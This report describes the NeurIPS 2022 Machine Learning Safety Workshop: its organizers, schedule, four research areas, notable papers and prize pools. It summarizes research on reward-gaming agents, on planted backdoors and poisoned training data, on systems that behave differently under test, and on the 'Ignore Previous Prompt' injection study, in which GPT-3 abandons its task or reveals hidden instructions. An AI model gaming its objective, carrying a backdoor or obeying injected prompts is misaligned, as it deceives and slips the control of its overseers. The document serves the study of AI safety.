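# The Machine Learning Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022

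## How the workshop was set up and who organized it

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety was a one-day online meeting held on 9 December 2022 as part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest yearly machine-learning conferences. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, set up the workshop, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, announced it on 26 July 2022. The organizers invited papers in four areas (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) and offered $100,000 in prizes. Half of the prize money was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. To the organizers' knowledge, no earlier workshop at a top machine-learning conference had emphasized existential risk.

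### NeurIPS and its workshops

NeurIPS dates from 1987. The conference centres on refereed papers, which authors present as talks or posters. According to ASSETs+'s *36th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS 2022* (2022), it also offers tutorials, a professional exposition and topical workshops with "a less formal setting".

Machine-learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, where papers in the main programme earn the most prestige. Workshops present newer, rougher work and are run by independent organizers, who propose a topic to the conference. If it is accepted, they issue their own call for papers, recruit reviewers and plan the day's programme. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, the four workshop chairs (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) excluded work that had already appeared at other machine-learning conferences, and they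 did not want workshops to repeat anything from the main NeurIPS programme.

A proposal had to fit on five pages. Three were for the event itself: a title and description of the topic, a list of invited speakers showing who had already agreed, an estimate of attendance, technical needs, a website address and a tagline of at most 140 characters. These pages also had to explain what the organizers had done to make the speakers and the organizing team demographically diverse. The other two pages covered the organizers' affiliations, research interests and experience of running similar events, and listed enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews. The chairs also wanted proposers to name the problems they hoped to see progress on and to explain how their workshop differed from the hundreds that NeurIPS had already hosted.

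Reviewers assessed each workshop proposal in writing, and the chairs then decided by consensus rather than by adding up scores. The chairs accepted 63 of the 106 proposals, or about six in ten (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). They sent proposers a short summary of the reviews but kept the reviews themselves private.

The *NeurIPS 2022 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gave proposers only four weeks to apply, from 6 May to 3 June, and set 3 July as the date for telling them the result. Hendrycks announced the workshop publicly a little over three weeks after that. To meet the June deadline, the Center, then only months old, must have had its topic, speakers and team reasonably settled by the start of that month.

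### The Center for AI Safety in 2022

The Center was founded in 2022 and was still little known to the public. Its open letter on AI risk, which hundreds of experts signed and newspapers around the world covered, came in May 2023. Hendrycks was already known among machine-learning researchers for ordinary technical work. *ML Safety*, a talk abstract with a short biography from about this time, describes him as a recent PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, who now directed the Center. It lists contributions that many in the audience would have used without thinking of safety. They include GELU, an activation function (the nonlinear step inside a neural network's units) used in BERT and GPT models; a baseline method for spotting inputs unlike a model's training data; and a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, the gap between the data a model learns from and the data it is later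 used on.

Much of the Center for AI Safety's work is field-building, which is meant to bring more researchers and effort into a research area. The Center's *CAIS Field Building* describes AI safety as a challenge too large for any single laboratory and discusses lowering barriers to entry for newcomers. It lists the workshop among past projects, alongside two others from the same year: a NeurIPS competition on detecting Trojans, which are hidden functions planted in a model, and prizes for robustness research at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. The Center held all three at conferences that researchers already attended.

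Holding the workshop at NeurIPS makes sense if the aim is to interest people who do not yet think of themselves as safety researchers. A separate safety conference would mostly have drawn people already convinced that safety matters. NeurIPS already had a large audience, and much of it came for workshops and other events outside the main program. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that the 2015 meeting drew almost 4,000 people for about 400 accepted papers, and that several popular workshops were standing room only. A workshop paper is also a familiar kind of academic output. A doctoral student could submit a result on adversarial attacks without first taking a position on human extinction, and would then encounter that larger question through the call for papers and the prize money. The organizers also got to write the call, which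 they could not have done for the main conference. The drawback is that workshop attendance is voluntary, so the audience is still partly self-selected.

Outside funding supported the Center's conference work, but it is unclear how much went to this event. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $1,433,000 for the Center, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. That phrase best fits the Trojan competition and may or may not cover the Machine Learning Safety Workshop's paper prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February 2023, two months after the event.

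### The organizers

The schedule NeurIPS published for the day lists five organizers: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. It doesn't give their affiliations, so those below come from other records and the organizers' careers. Hendrycks was at the Center for AI Safety. Song and Steinhardt were professors at Berkeley, where they had supervised Hendrycks's doctorate. Carlini, a specialist in attacks on neural networks, worked at Google, and Krakovna was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's sister company in London.

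A former student and his two advisers made up the majority of the team. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), the roadmap from which the workshop took its four areas, was written by three of the organizers, Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt, with John Schulman of OpenAI, who was not an organizer. The workshop chairs had asked for a range of affiliations and viewpoints, and had complained of past teams whose members had all recently come from one institution. This team narrowly avoided that problem by including two industry laboratories and people of different seniority. Its size also fit the guidance of the chairs, who saw no clear need for more than five or six organizers.

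Steinhardt had already co-organized a workshop on aligned AI at NeurIPS in 2017, and Krakovna had co-organized one on safe machine learning in 2019. Under the chairs' rules, none of the five organizers could give a talk at their own workshop, but they could introduce the day or moderate a panel.

### Date and place

NeurIPS 2022 was a hybrid conference, with a week in New Orleans followed by a virtual week. In-person workshops took place on Friday 2 and Saturday 3 December, and virtual workshops on Friday 9 December. The chairs' list of accepted workshops includes this one among the fifteen virtual workshops on 9 December. The schedule gives the same date and lists the hours as 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. Chicago time, which was the seven-hour maximum for virtual workshops. A tracking sheet that NeurIPS (2022) kept for workshop logistics also marks it as virtual and has ticks confirming that it began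 on 9 December and kept to the time limit. A safety newsletter from the second week of December, sent before the sessions began, also described the workshop as happening that day.

The list, the schedule and the tracking sheet date the workshop to 9 December, but the video of its panel, NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), is dated 2 December. The speakers are unlikely to have recorded the panel a week early, since the conference's own entry for the session is titled *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers* (2022). The video host probably stamped recordings with 2 December because it was the first day of workshops at the conference. This explanation is a guess, but a single video date is weak evidence against the other three records, so this report uses 9 December.

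People often place the workshop in New Orleans because they name a conference by its city, which in 2022 was New Orleans. A safety meetup did take place at the New Orleans Convention Center, where David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer hosted an informal gathering in Room 394, listed in the conference app as the "ML Safety NeurIPS Social" (NeurIPS, 2022). Lummis also helped organize a separate AI safety unconference, a meeting where the participants largely set the agenda. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) credits the Center for AI Safety as a partner. A later writer could easily confuse the three events, since two were linked to the Center and two had nearly the same name.

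### Was it the first of its kind?

The organizers announced the event as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss" existential risks.

There had been safety workshops before this one. Researchers had been meeting at NeurIPS and its sister conferences for years to discuss attacks on models, privacy and security. *Related Workshops*, a list compiled by the organizers of the 2023 workshop BANDS, goes back to a 2017 workshop on machine learning and computer security. Also in 2017, Steinhardt and four colleagues ran *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NeurIPS, which was much closer to the Center's concerns. In their description, they start from agents that "hack" the reward they are trained on and ask how to build systems that reliably pursue what a user intends, including in situations nobody foresaw. The description mentions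 society at large, but not extinction or catastrophe.

The most similar earlier workshop was the 2019 Safe ML workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* divided the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does), and listed bringing together researchers on near-term and long-term safety as one of the workshop's aims. About 100 people attended, according to Krakovna (2019) in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*. But only five of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while fourteen dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Authors left to choose their own topics submitted the kind of work the field was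 already doing. Krakovna, who helped organize both workshops, would have had good reason to want a stronger incentive the next time.

Two more workshops took place in 2022. SafeAI met on 28 February and 1 March at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It was planned for Vancouver, but the opening slides of SafeAI (2022) list it as virtual. The organizers of SafeAI (2021) had invited papers on reward hacking, on corrigibility (whether people can correct or interrupt a system) and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Much the same team ran a sister workshop in Vienna on 24 and 25 July at IJCAI-ECAI, the joint meeting of the main international and European AI conferences (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). It ended the day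 before Hendrycks's announcement. The call for papers from AISafety (2022) opens with growing concern about the risks of AI and mentions the prospect of general intelligence. Neither call mentions existential risk. Both conferences cover AI as a whole, so a strict reading of "top ML conference" could exclude these workshops anyway.

The hardest case for the claim is "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium held in December 2015 at NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS. According to *NIPS 2015* (2015), on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the programme included a panel on whether and when human-level AI would arrive, a talk by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and a closing panel on research priorities titled "What if we succeed?" Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, describes a debate in which Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worrying about human-level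 AI to worrying about travel to Alpha Centauri, and Shane Legg of DeepMind answered that such a large transition called for preparation. Krakovna had also helped organize this symposium, so at least one of the 2022 organizers knew about it.

The symposium is consistent with the claim mainly because it was not a workshop. This distinction is more substantive than it sounds. *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) explains that the 2015 committee revived symposia as a distinct, longer format for questions of wide interest, and that this one ranged from short-term effects to "long term fears". Jobs, privacy and legal liability took up much of the day, and there was no call for papers on existential risk. Still, shortening the claim to "the first discussion of existential risk at NeurIPS" would make it false, or very nearly so.

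This test of the claim has a weakness, because a published description shows only what organizers advertised. Speakers at any of the earlier workshops may have talked about extinction even if the description didn't mention it. The 2022 workshop would fail the same test, since its entry in the NeurIPS schedule refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and never uses the word "existential". The emphasis on existential risk was in Hendrycks's announcement, which he posted on forums whose readers already cared about the subject, and in the $50,000 for papers that addressed it. None of the earlier calls had offered money for such papers.

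## The four research areas in the call for papers

The workshop's four areas come from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks and his co-authors first released in September 2021. This research agenda lists open problems and suggests how to start on each. They expected most readers to be technical machine-learning researchers, so they mainly suggest experiments and new methods and leave policy to others.

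The four research areas divide the field by what researchers can do about a hazard. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, alignment means reducing those inherent in a model, and systemic safety means reducing those in the wider system around it. In an earlier version, the authors called this last area "External Safety" and described alignment as steering ML systems. The later wording is more consistent because it describes all four areas in terms of hazards. The authors argue that safety needs all four, using the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer of protection has holes but several layers together stop most of what a single layer would let through.

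Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen its network traffic and block attacks. Robustness research would help the model recognize attacks disguised as ordinary traffic and cope with traffic unlike anything in its training data. Monitoring would help staff notice odd behavior, or discover that someone had tampered with the training data so that the model lets through anything carrying a secret marker. Alignment research concerns the model's objective. If the hospital trained the model to minimize complaints about blocked traffic, the model could score well by blocking almost nothing. Systemic safety covers the use of the model to screen traffic, because the screening protects the hospital's other systems, including any other AI models on the network.

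The organizers worded the call slightly differently in each place they published it, and no version exactly matches the 2021 agenda. The workshop papers below illustrate the areas. This report, not the papers' authors, sorted them by subject.

### Robustness

The 2021 agenda describes two robustness problems. The first is handling rare and extreme events, called Black Swans in the agenda, and other situations far from the training data. The second is withstanding adversaries who design inputs to make a model fail. An adversary can also be a neural network. If one network scores another's behavior, the second can raise its score by finding behavior that the first misjudges. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want researchers to test learned reward functions for loopholes, much as they would test an image classifier.

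In the July announcement, Hendrycks described robustness only as resisting adversaries. The NeurIPS schedule and the ML Safety Newsletter also included handling unusual situations. The announcement was probably abbreviated, since it referred readers to the 2021 agenda for details. Researchers working on unusual data could also submit to a separate NeurIPS 2022 workshop on distribution shifts.

An example from the workshop is the poster *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, by Mayo, Cummings and colleagues. They measured the difficulty of images by how long people needed to see them before recognizing the object. They then attacked image classifiers with increasing strength and measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. Classifiers were more robust on images that people recognized quickly than on images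 that took several seconds. Defenses also helped much more on the easy images. Standard test sets consist mostly of easy images, so they probably make both models and defenses look better than they would be in use.

This measure may be flawed because the curve starts at the model's accuracy with no attack, which is already lower on hard images. Unless the researchers corrected for this, part of the gap reflects ordinary difficulty rather than vulnerability to attack. The same applies to the defenses, which can't restore accuracy the model lacked before the attack.

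The group's larger study, *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the main conference a year later. It used images of 50 kinds of household object from two standard collections, ImageNet and ObjectNet. The researchers showed each image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then asked the viewer to pick the object from 50 names. The 2,647 online participants provided 200,382 usable judgments of 4,771 images. The difficulty of an image was the shortest viewing time at which half of the viewers got it right. On this measure, slightly under 90% of benchmark performance came from easy images. Three model-based measures together explained about half of the variation in difficulty: how early in training a model learns an image, how deep in the network its prediction stops changing, and how well the image resists attack. This result supports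 the link in the workshop poster, though it doesn't show how much of the explained variation is due to resistance to attack.

Models with more human-like vision are not necessarily safer. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 144 vision models on 105 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model resembles biological vision. ("Alignment" in the title means this resemblance, not the workshop's research area.) A model's average score predicted its robustness poorly, explaining 6% of the variance, although some individual benchmarks predicted it well. This result and that of Mayo and colleagues can both be right, because this study compares models and theirs compares images.

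### Monitoring

In the 2021 agenda, monitoring covers anomaly detection, getting models to give honest and well-calibrated outputs, and finding hidden functions. An attacker can deliberately plant a hidden function, called a backdoor or Trojan, by editing a model's weights or by posting poisoned images, code or sentences online where developers will collect them as training data. The model then behaves normally until a trigger appears. Other hidden functions emerge unintentionally as models get larger. For example, larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic without explicit training in it.

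Hendrycks and colleagues worry that some functions may resist detection. They cite digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a researcher was testing them and behaved differently afterwards. Among other things, they suggest planting hidden functions in a model and checking whether detectors find them.

The announcement listed interpretability and transparency research first under monitoring, on the grounds that it could help people understand the goals and thought processes of advanced AI systems. Interpretability means working out how a model produces its outputs. The 2021 agenda does not list it as a separate problem, and its closest suggestion is to predict a model's capabilities from its weights alone. The announcement also named anomaly detection and Trojans but left out honesty and calibration.

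The best-known monitoring paper at the workshop is probably *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien, Steinhardt and colleagues (2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, works out who receives something in a sentence. If a sentence starts with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' raw scores, or logits, was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

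To find the parts responsible, the researchers concentrated on attention heads, which move information from one word to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" then fell sharply, that head mattered. They began with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards to the heads that feed them.

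They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Three of these classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
- S-inhibition heads use that signal to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The researchers tested the copying separately by simulating a name mover head that attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found backup heads that take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the usual ones. This complicates monitoring in general, because disabling a part to see what it does can change what the other parts do.

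Wang and colleagues set three tests for their explanation. The circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model, contain every part the model uses for it, and contain nothing irrelevant. It did much better than a simpler alternative circuit but failed the most demanding versions of the tests. They also did not explain most of the model's MLPs, its other type of layer, and GPT-2 small could not do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first.

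The task has remained a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small sometimes fails, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is lower than 99.3% probably because an answer counts as correct only if the right name beats every other possible word, not just the wrong name. The circuit may now be too famous for some purposes, because an AI agent that appears to discover it could be remembering it, along with errors about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description has the main types of head right, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and wrongly says that the S-inhibition heads suppress "John" directly in the output.

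### Alignment

Hendrycks and colleagues build their account of alignment around objectives, and they see four difficulties:

- **Specification:** Wellbeing is hard to measure, so companies optimize clicks and watch time instead.
- **Optimization:** Even a well-chosen goal may be hard to pursue, for example because short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict.
- **Brittleness:** A model may exploit flaws in a stand-in for the real goal. In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way and crashing into other boats instead of finishing.
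- **Unintended consequences:** An agent may cause harm that neither it nor the people who set its goal were aiming at.

For alignment, the organizers kept the 2021 agenda's core idea of representing and safely optimizing human values that are hard to specify. In the announcement, Hendrycks added two topics: stopping agents from pursuing unintended subgoals, and making them corrigible (open to correction). The agenda mentions self-preservation and power-seeking only briefly, near the end of its alignment section. The schedule on the NeurIPS website mentions neither of the topics Hendrycks added, so its description of alignment is narrower and less alarming than the announcement's.

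One of the alignment papers tested debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they can't easily check themselves. Two sides argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had already tested a simple version. People who knew a long text wrote an argument for a correct answer and another for a wrong one, and judges who had not read the whole text chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

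For the workshop paper, the group added a round of counter-arguments, since a real debate allows replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges did about equally well with or without the arguments. The researchers limit their conclusion to reading comprehension, which seems right, because two rounds is a short debate and some questions may depend less on details buried in a long text. Still, the negative result is experimental evidence about a proposal that researchers had mostly defended with theory.

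Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue against the "reward hypothesis" in reinforcement learning, according to which any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. An agent that goes from state s to state s′ by action a receives the reward R(s, a, s′), and it learns to maximize the expected sum of these rewards over time, often with later ones counting for less. Skalse and Abate argue that this form can't express some goals, such as always being able to return to the starting state.

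For example, a robot might walk down the same corridor in two buildings without ever turning back. The door behind it stays unlocked in the first building and locks in the second. The robot passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both, so it collects the same reward, but it has obeyed the instruction only in the first. A designer could fix this case by including the state of the door in the description of each state, but a general fix would require knowing beforehand everything that might block the way back. The 2021 agenda recommends agents that prefer reversible actions, but a simple reward may not be enough to specify that preference.

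Some goals that involve avoiding risk cause trouble for a different reason, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), from the same month as the workshop, discusses. The best action for these goals depends on what has already happened and not just on the current state. No ordinary reward function of the kind above can reproduce such a goal, because maximizing its expected total never requires looking back. Skalse and Abate seem to have continued their argument in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), whose full title lists multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. "Modal" is their term for goals about what an agent could do, like the instruction to the robot.

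### Systemic safety

Systemic safety uses machine learning as a tool, while the other areas try to fix problems in machine learning itself. One of the two examples Hendrycks and colleagues give is cybersecurity, where models could detect intruders, find weaknesses in software and eventually repair them. They ask for methods that are clearly defensive, since AI could also make attacks cheaper and faster.

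Their second example is better decision-making in governments and military command centers. They point to the Cold War, when misunderstandings nearly led to disaster even though nuclear weapons worked reliably. AI could help by forecasting events or raising considerations that leaders have missed. Researchers could test a forecasting model by giving it only data from before a historical event and seeing whether it predicts what happened. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised a forecasting competition in the same issue as the workshop. One sample question was whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before 2023.

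The organizers kept both examples and added cooperation, which the 2021 agenda mentions in one sentence as a possible future topic. The NeurIPS schedule also replaces political leaders and command centers with "public servants", a milder and much broader term.

Systemic safety seems to have attracted less work than the other areas. Of the fifteen papers highlighted in a safety newsletter on the day of the workshop, only two come close to fitting. One was about language models that detect malware. The other, a poster, treated alignment as a problem for individuals, organizations and countries together, with content policy as a case study. It fits only loosely, because it is about systems of people but doesn't use machine learning to protect them. Papers chosen for being interesting are a poor sample, but a shortage would not be surprising. The agenda noted that there was very little research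 on deep learning for cybersecurity, and called its own approach to decision-making speculative.

### How well the division works

The four areas overlap, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. Anomaly detection belongs to monitoring, but it can also reveal an agent that is gaming its objective (alignment) or an intruder on a network (systemic safety). If the hospital's traffic model misses an attack, the cause could be a clever disguise, a planted backdoor or a badly chosen objective, and the staff may not know which. The scheme therefore classifies research better than accidents, because a new method usually has one main purpose, while a single accident can involve several kinds of failure.

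Systemic safety has the vaguest boundary. Almost any useful forecasting or security tool could qualify if its developers argued that it made the world calmer or better defended. Later writers have also changed its meaning. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adopts all four areas, but under systemic safety it discusses using conventional software security to protect AI systems, whereas the 2021 agenda proposed using AI to provide the protection.

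The agenda supports work on privacy, fairness, ethics and AI policy but places it outside its scope. This partly excludes the question of whose values an AI system should follow. The agenda discusses companies whose interests differ from the public's, then turns to technical problems that would remain even if society had chosen ideal goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes the agenda's version of alignment as matching an AI's goals to what its designers intended. This aim is narrower than matching human values, and a company could achieve it while still harming the public.

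The four-area division was broader than earlier schemes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* contrasts it with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper that mostly covered robustness and alignment. The 2019 Safe ML workshop's division into specification, robustness and assurance had no clear place for systemic safety either.

The field has not since settled on these four areas. In February 2025 the US National Science Foundation funded a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania on the future of safety research. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), divides the work by stage: defining safety, designing for it, analyzing whether a system has it, and studying attacks and defenses. The report covers robustness mainly under design and attacks, and monitoring under analysis, but has no headings for alignment or systemic safety. Many participants came from control theory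 and formal verification, where engineers normally begin with a precise requirement, such as a drone never hitting the ceiling, and then try to prove that a system meets it.

The participants could not agree on a concise definition of safety, and they stressed that it depends on context. A robot spilling water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs care. They also thought a system could meet its technical requirements and still seem unsafe to its users, for instance because it can't explain its behavior or its limits. The 2021 agenda includes related ideas under monitoring, such as honesty and calibration, but it doesn't treat users' sense of safety as a research problem.

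## How papers were submitted, reviewed, rewarded and presented

Authors had a little over nine weeks to prepare a paper, from Hendrycks's announcement on 26 July 2022 to the deadline of 30 September. The organizers had twenty days to review the submissions, because NeurIPS required all its workshops to send decisions by 20 October. Accepted authors then had seven weeks to prepare for the online poster sessions on 9 December.

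### Submission and review

Authors submitted papers through CMT, Microsoft's conference management system. Many other NeurIPS workshops that year used OpenReview, where organizers can make submissions and reviews public. CMT keeps both private, which may be why the number of submissions isn't on record. Without that number, nobody outside the organizing team can calculate an acceptance rate.

The number of accepted papers is better documented. *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, a prizewinning essay by the software consultancy AE Studio, puts it at over one hundred. A prizewinner has some reason to make the competition look large, but anyone could have checked the figure because the accepted papers were online before the sessions began. The workshop accepted roughly three times as many papers as the 2019 Safe ML workshop.

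Several of the rules are unconfirmed. Neither Hendrycks's announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, nor the ML Safety Newsletter specifies a page limit, whether authors had to hide their names from reviewers, how many reviewers read each paper, or how the organizers handled conflicts of interest. The newsletter linked to the workshop's website, where authors would have looked for such rules.

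The conference's general advice, from Sedghi and colleagues, was that each paper should get three reviews and no reviewer should take on more than three papers. A hundred accepted papers would therefore need at least 300 reviews and 100 reviewers, and rejected papers would add to both numbers. The organizers listed their reviewers in June, before they knew how many papers would arrive. They may have met the target, but it would have taken a large team working quickly.

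Conflicts of interest were inevitable because the organizers belonged to the small field they were judging. Steinhardt was an author of one of the workshop's papers, the GPT-2 small circuit study. AE Studio lists Berkeley and DeepMind among the winners' institutions, and three of the five organizers worked at one or the other. Both produced a lot of safety research, so their winning prizes is not evidence of favouritism. Conferences usually bar people from judging their colleagues' papers, and the organizers may well have done the same.

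The workshop was non-archival in practice, meaning that authors could present a paper there and still publish the work elsewhere. For example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues presented a poster, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, on training a program to beat KataGo, a leading Go-playing system, by exploiting its weaknesses. They also presented it at the Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop on the same day. The work then appeared in the 2023 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

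The Go paper also shows how unfinished workshop papers can be. In the abstract for the safety workshop, the attack wins more than 50% of games against KataGo when KataGo searches deeply enough to be near-superhuman. The figure in the other workshop's abstract is more than 80%. By the 2023 version, human experts could learn to use the attack themselves, and it worked on other Go systems without further training.

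### The two prize pools

The first pool of $50,000 was for the best papers. The second was for authors who, in the words of *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, "adequately explain" how their work relates to existential risk from AI. The word "adequately" suggests that everyone who met a standard would get a share, so the size of each share would have depended on how many authors met it. The announcement doesn't give the number or size of the awards, or rule out winning from both pools.

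The ML Safety Newsletter described the second pool more broadly than the announcement did, as covering papers on reducing "catastrophic or existential risks". Its heading called these papers "AI Risk Analyses". Under this description, an author could reasonably have entered a paper about a disaster well short of extinction without connecting it to existential risk. The announcement's wording would have required that connection.

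Ten papers won best-paper awards, according to AE Studio. The company won for "Ignore Previous Prompt", which showed that simple text inputs could make GPT-3 abandon its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. AE Studio gives the award's category as "adversarial robustness", so the organizers may have sorted the awards by subject. In *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, the University of Oxford reported a second winner, "All's Well That Ends Well", by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate. They studied penalties that discourage a reinforcement-learning agent from causing side effects while letting it finish its task.

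AE Studio says other winning papers came from MIT, DeepMind and Berkeley, and names Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, among the winners. Russell co-wrote the Go paper, so it probably won, though he could have won with different work.

Neither winner's account gives an amount. If the organizers split the money equally, each best-paper award was $5,000. The second pool has no documented winners or payments, so it is unconfirmed whether the organizers paid out the full $100,000.

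### What an x-risk analysis had to contain

The announcement's only condition for the second pool was that an analysis engage with existing arguments for existential risks or with strategies to reduce them. A sentence saying that safer AI is good for humanity would presumably not have been enough. For the arguments, Hendrycks pointed authors to the essay "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", which relates each research area to existential risk.

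*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes a template, a fifteen-question "X-Risk Sheet" that authors can attach to a paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika released the paper in June, revised it five days before the workshop's announcement, and revised it again ten days before the deadline. The announcement doesn't require authors to use the sheet, but the sheet is the clearest guide to what Hendrycks thought a good analysis should cover.

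The sheet's first part is about long-term effects. Authors explain how the work is meant to reduce existential risk, which hazards or failures it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or would at least be highly beneficial. Four tick-boxes then ask about possible weaknesses:

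- **Result fragility:** The findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, depend heavily on fine-tuned settings, or have not been shown on leading tasks or models.
- **Problem difficulty:** No practical system could plausibly ever do the task much better than people.
- **Human unreliability:** The approach depends strongly on hand-built features, expert supervision or people being reliable.
- **Competitive pressures:** Using the approach would mean giving up a lot of general capability or economic value.

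A good paper might have to tick some of these boxes. For example, the circuit study used GPT-2 small, which was far from a leading model by 2022, and debate depends on human judges. According to the sheet, no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

In the second part, authors compare the work's effect on safety with its effect on general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficiency. Hendrycks and Mazeika want research to improve safety relative to capabilities. More accurate models often make fewer dangerous mistakes, but if improving accuracy counted as safety research, almost any progress in AI would qualify. Authors therefore have to explain why their work helps safety more than it helps capabilities. They also have to "red team" it by describing a way it could speed up AI progress or bring existential risks closer. They can describe uncertainties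 in the last question.

This comparison can be difficult. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, highlights a paper with a new formula for scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size or training. The formula fitted the data better than simpler ones. Better predictions could help people notice a dangerous ability before it appears, but they could also help a company decide how to spend its next training budget. The sheet would require the authors to discuss both uses, but it has no way to measure which effect is larger.

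### The dispute over paying for analyses

The main argument for the prize is that it made authors state how their work was supposed to reduce risk. Papers on adversarial examples often open with the example of a misread road sign and then move on to the experiments. An author writing an x-risk analysis has to name a hazard and explain step by step how the result would make it less likely, so readers can dispute a particular step. The red-teaming question also brings out possible harms, which authors have little reason to mention when they want reviewers to like a paper.

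Payment makes some sense because academic careers reward results much more than appendices about extinction risk. NeurIPS had already tried requiring authors to think about consequences, first through a broader impact statement in 2020 and then through a checklist in 2021. A prize reaches fewer people than a universal requirement, but it gives them a reason to do the work well, while a requirement encourages people to write the minimum.

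The prizes also gave authors a reason to write what the judges wanted to read. An author could leave the experiments unchanged, add two pages connecting them to existential risk, and win a prize. Nobody can observe how much a robustness paper has lowered the chance of human extinction, so the judges could only assess the reasoning in the analysis. Other prizes in the same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter were harder to win with good framing. Entrants in the $50,000 Trojan competition had to detect hidden functions, and the $625,000 forecasting competition concerned events whose outcomes would become known.

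The organizers' guidance may have made this worse. Hendrycks helped write the research agenda, the template and the recommended essay. A newcomer who read all three would have learned one group's account of the risk and could have won by repeating it. In the announcement, the organizers did not ask authors to agree with that account, but they offered no separate prize for arguing that the risk was small.

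Hendrycks and Mazeika give the best reply to the charge that the workshop rewarded framing. They think AI research lacks systematic discussion of long-tail and speculative risks, and offer the sheet as a way to make that discussion more precise. Authors use its tick-boxes to record points against their own work, which a purely promotional essay would leave out. This helps, although authors grade themselves, and someone who wants a prize may leave a box empty. A better test would be whether authors chose different experiments after writing an analysis. They would be more likely to do so if they wrote it early in a project, but the workshop rewarded analyses attached to finished papers.

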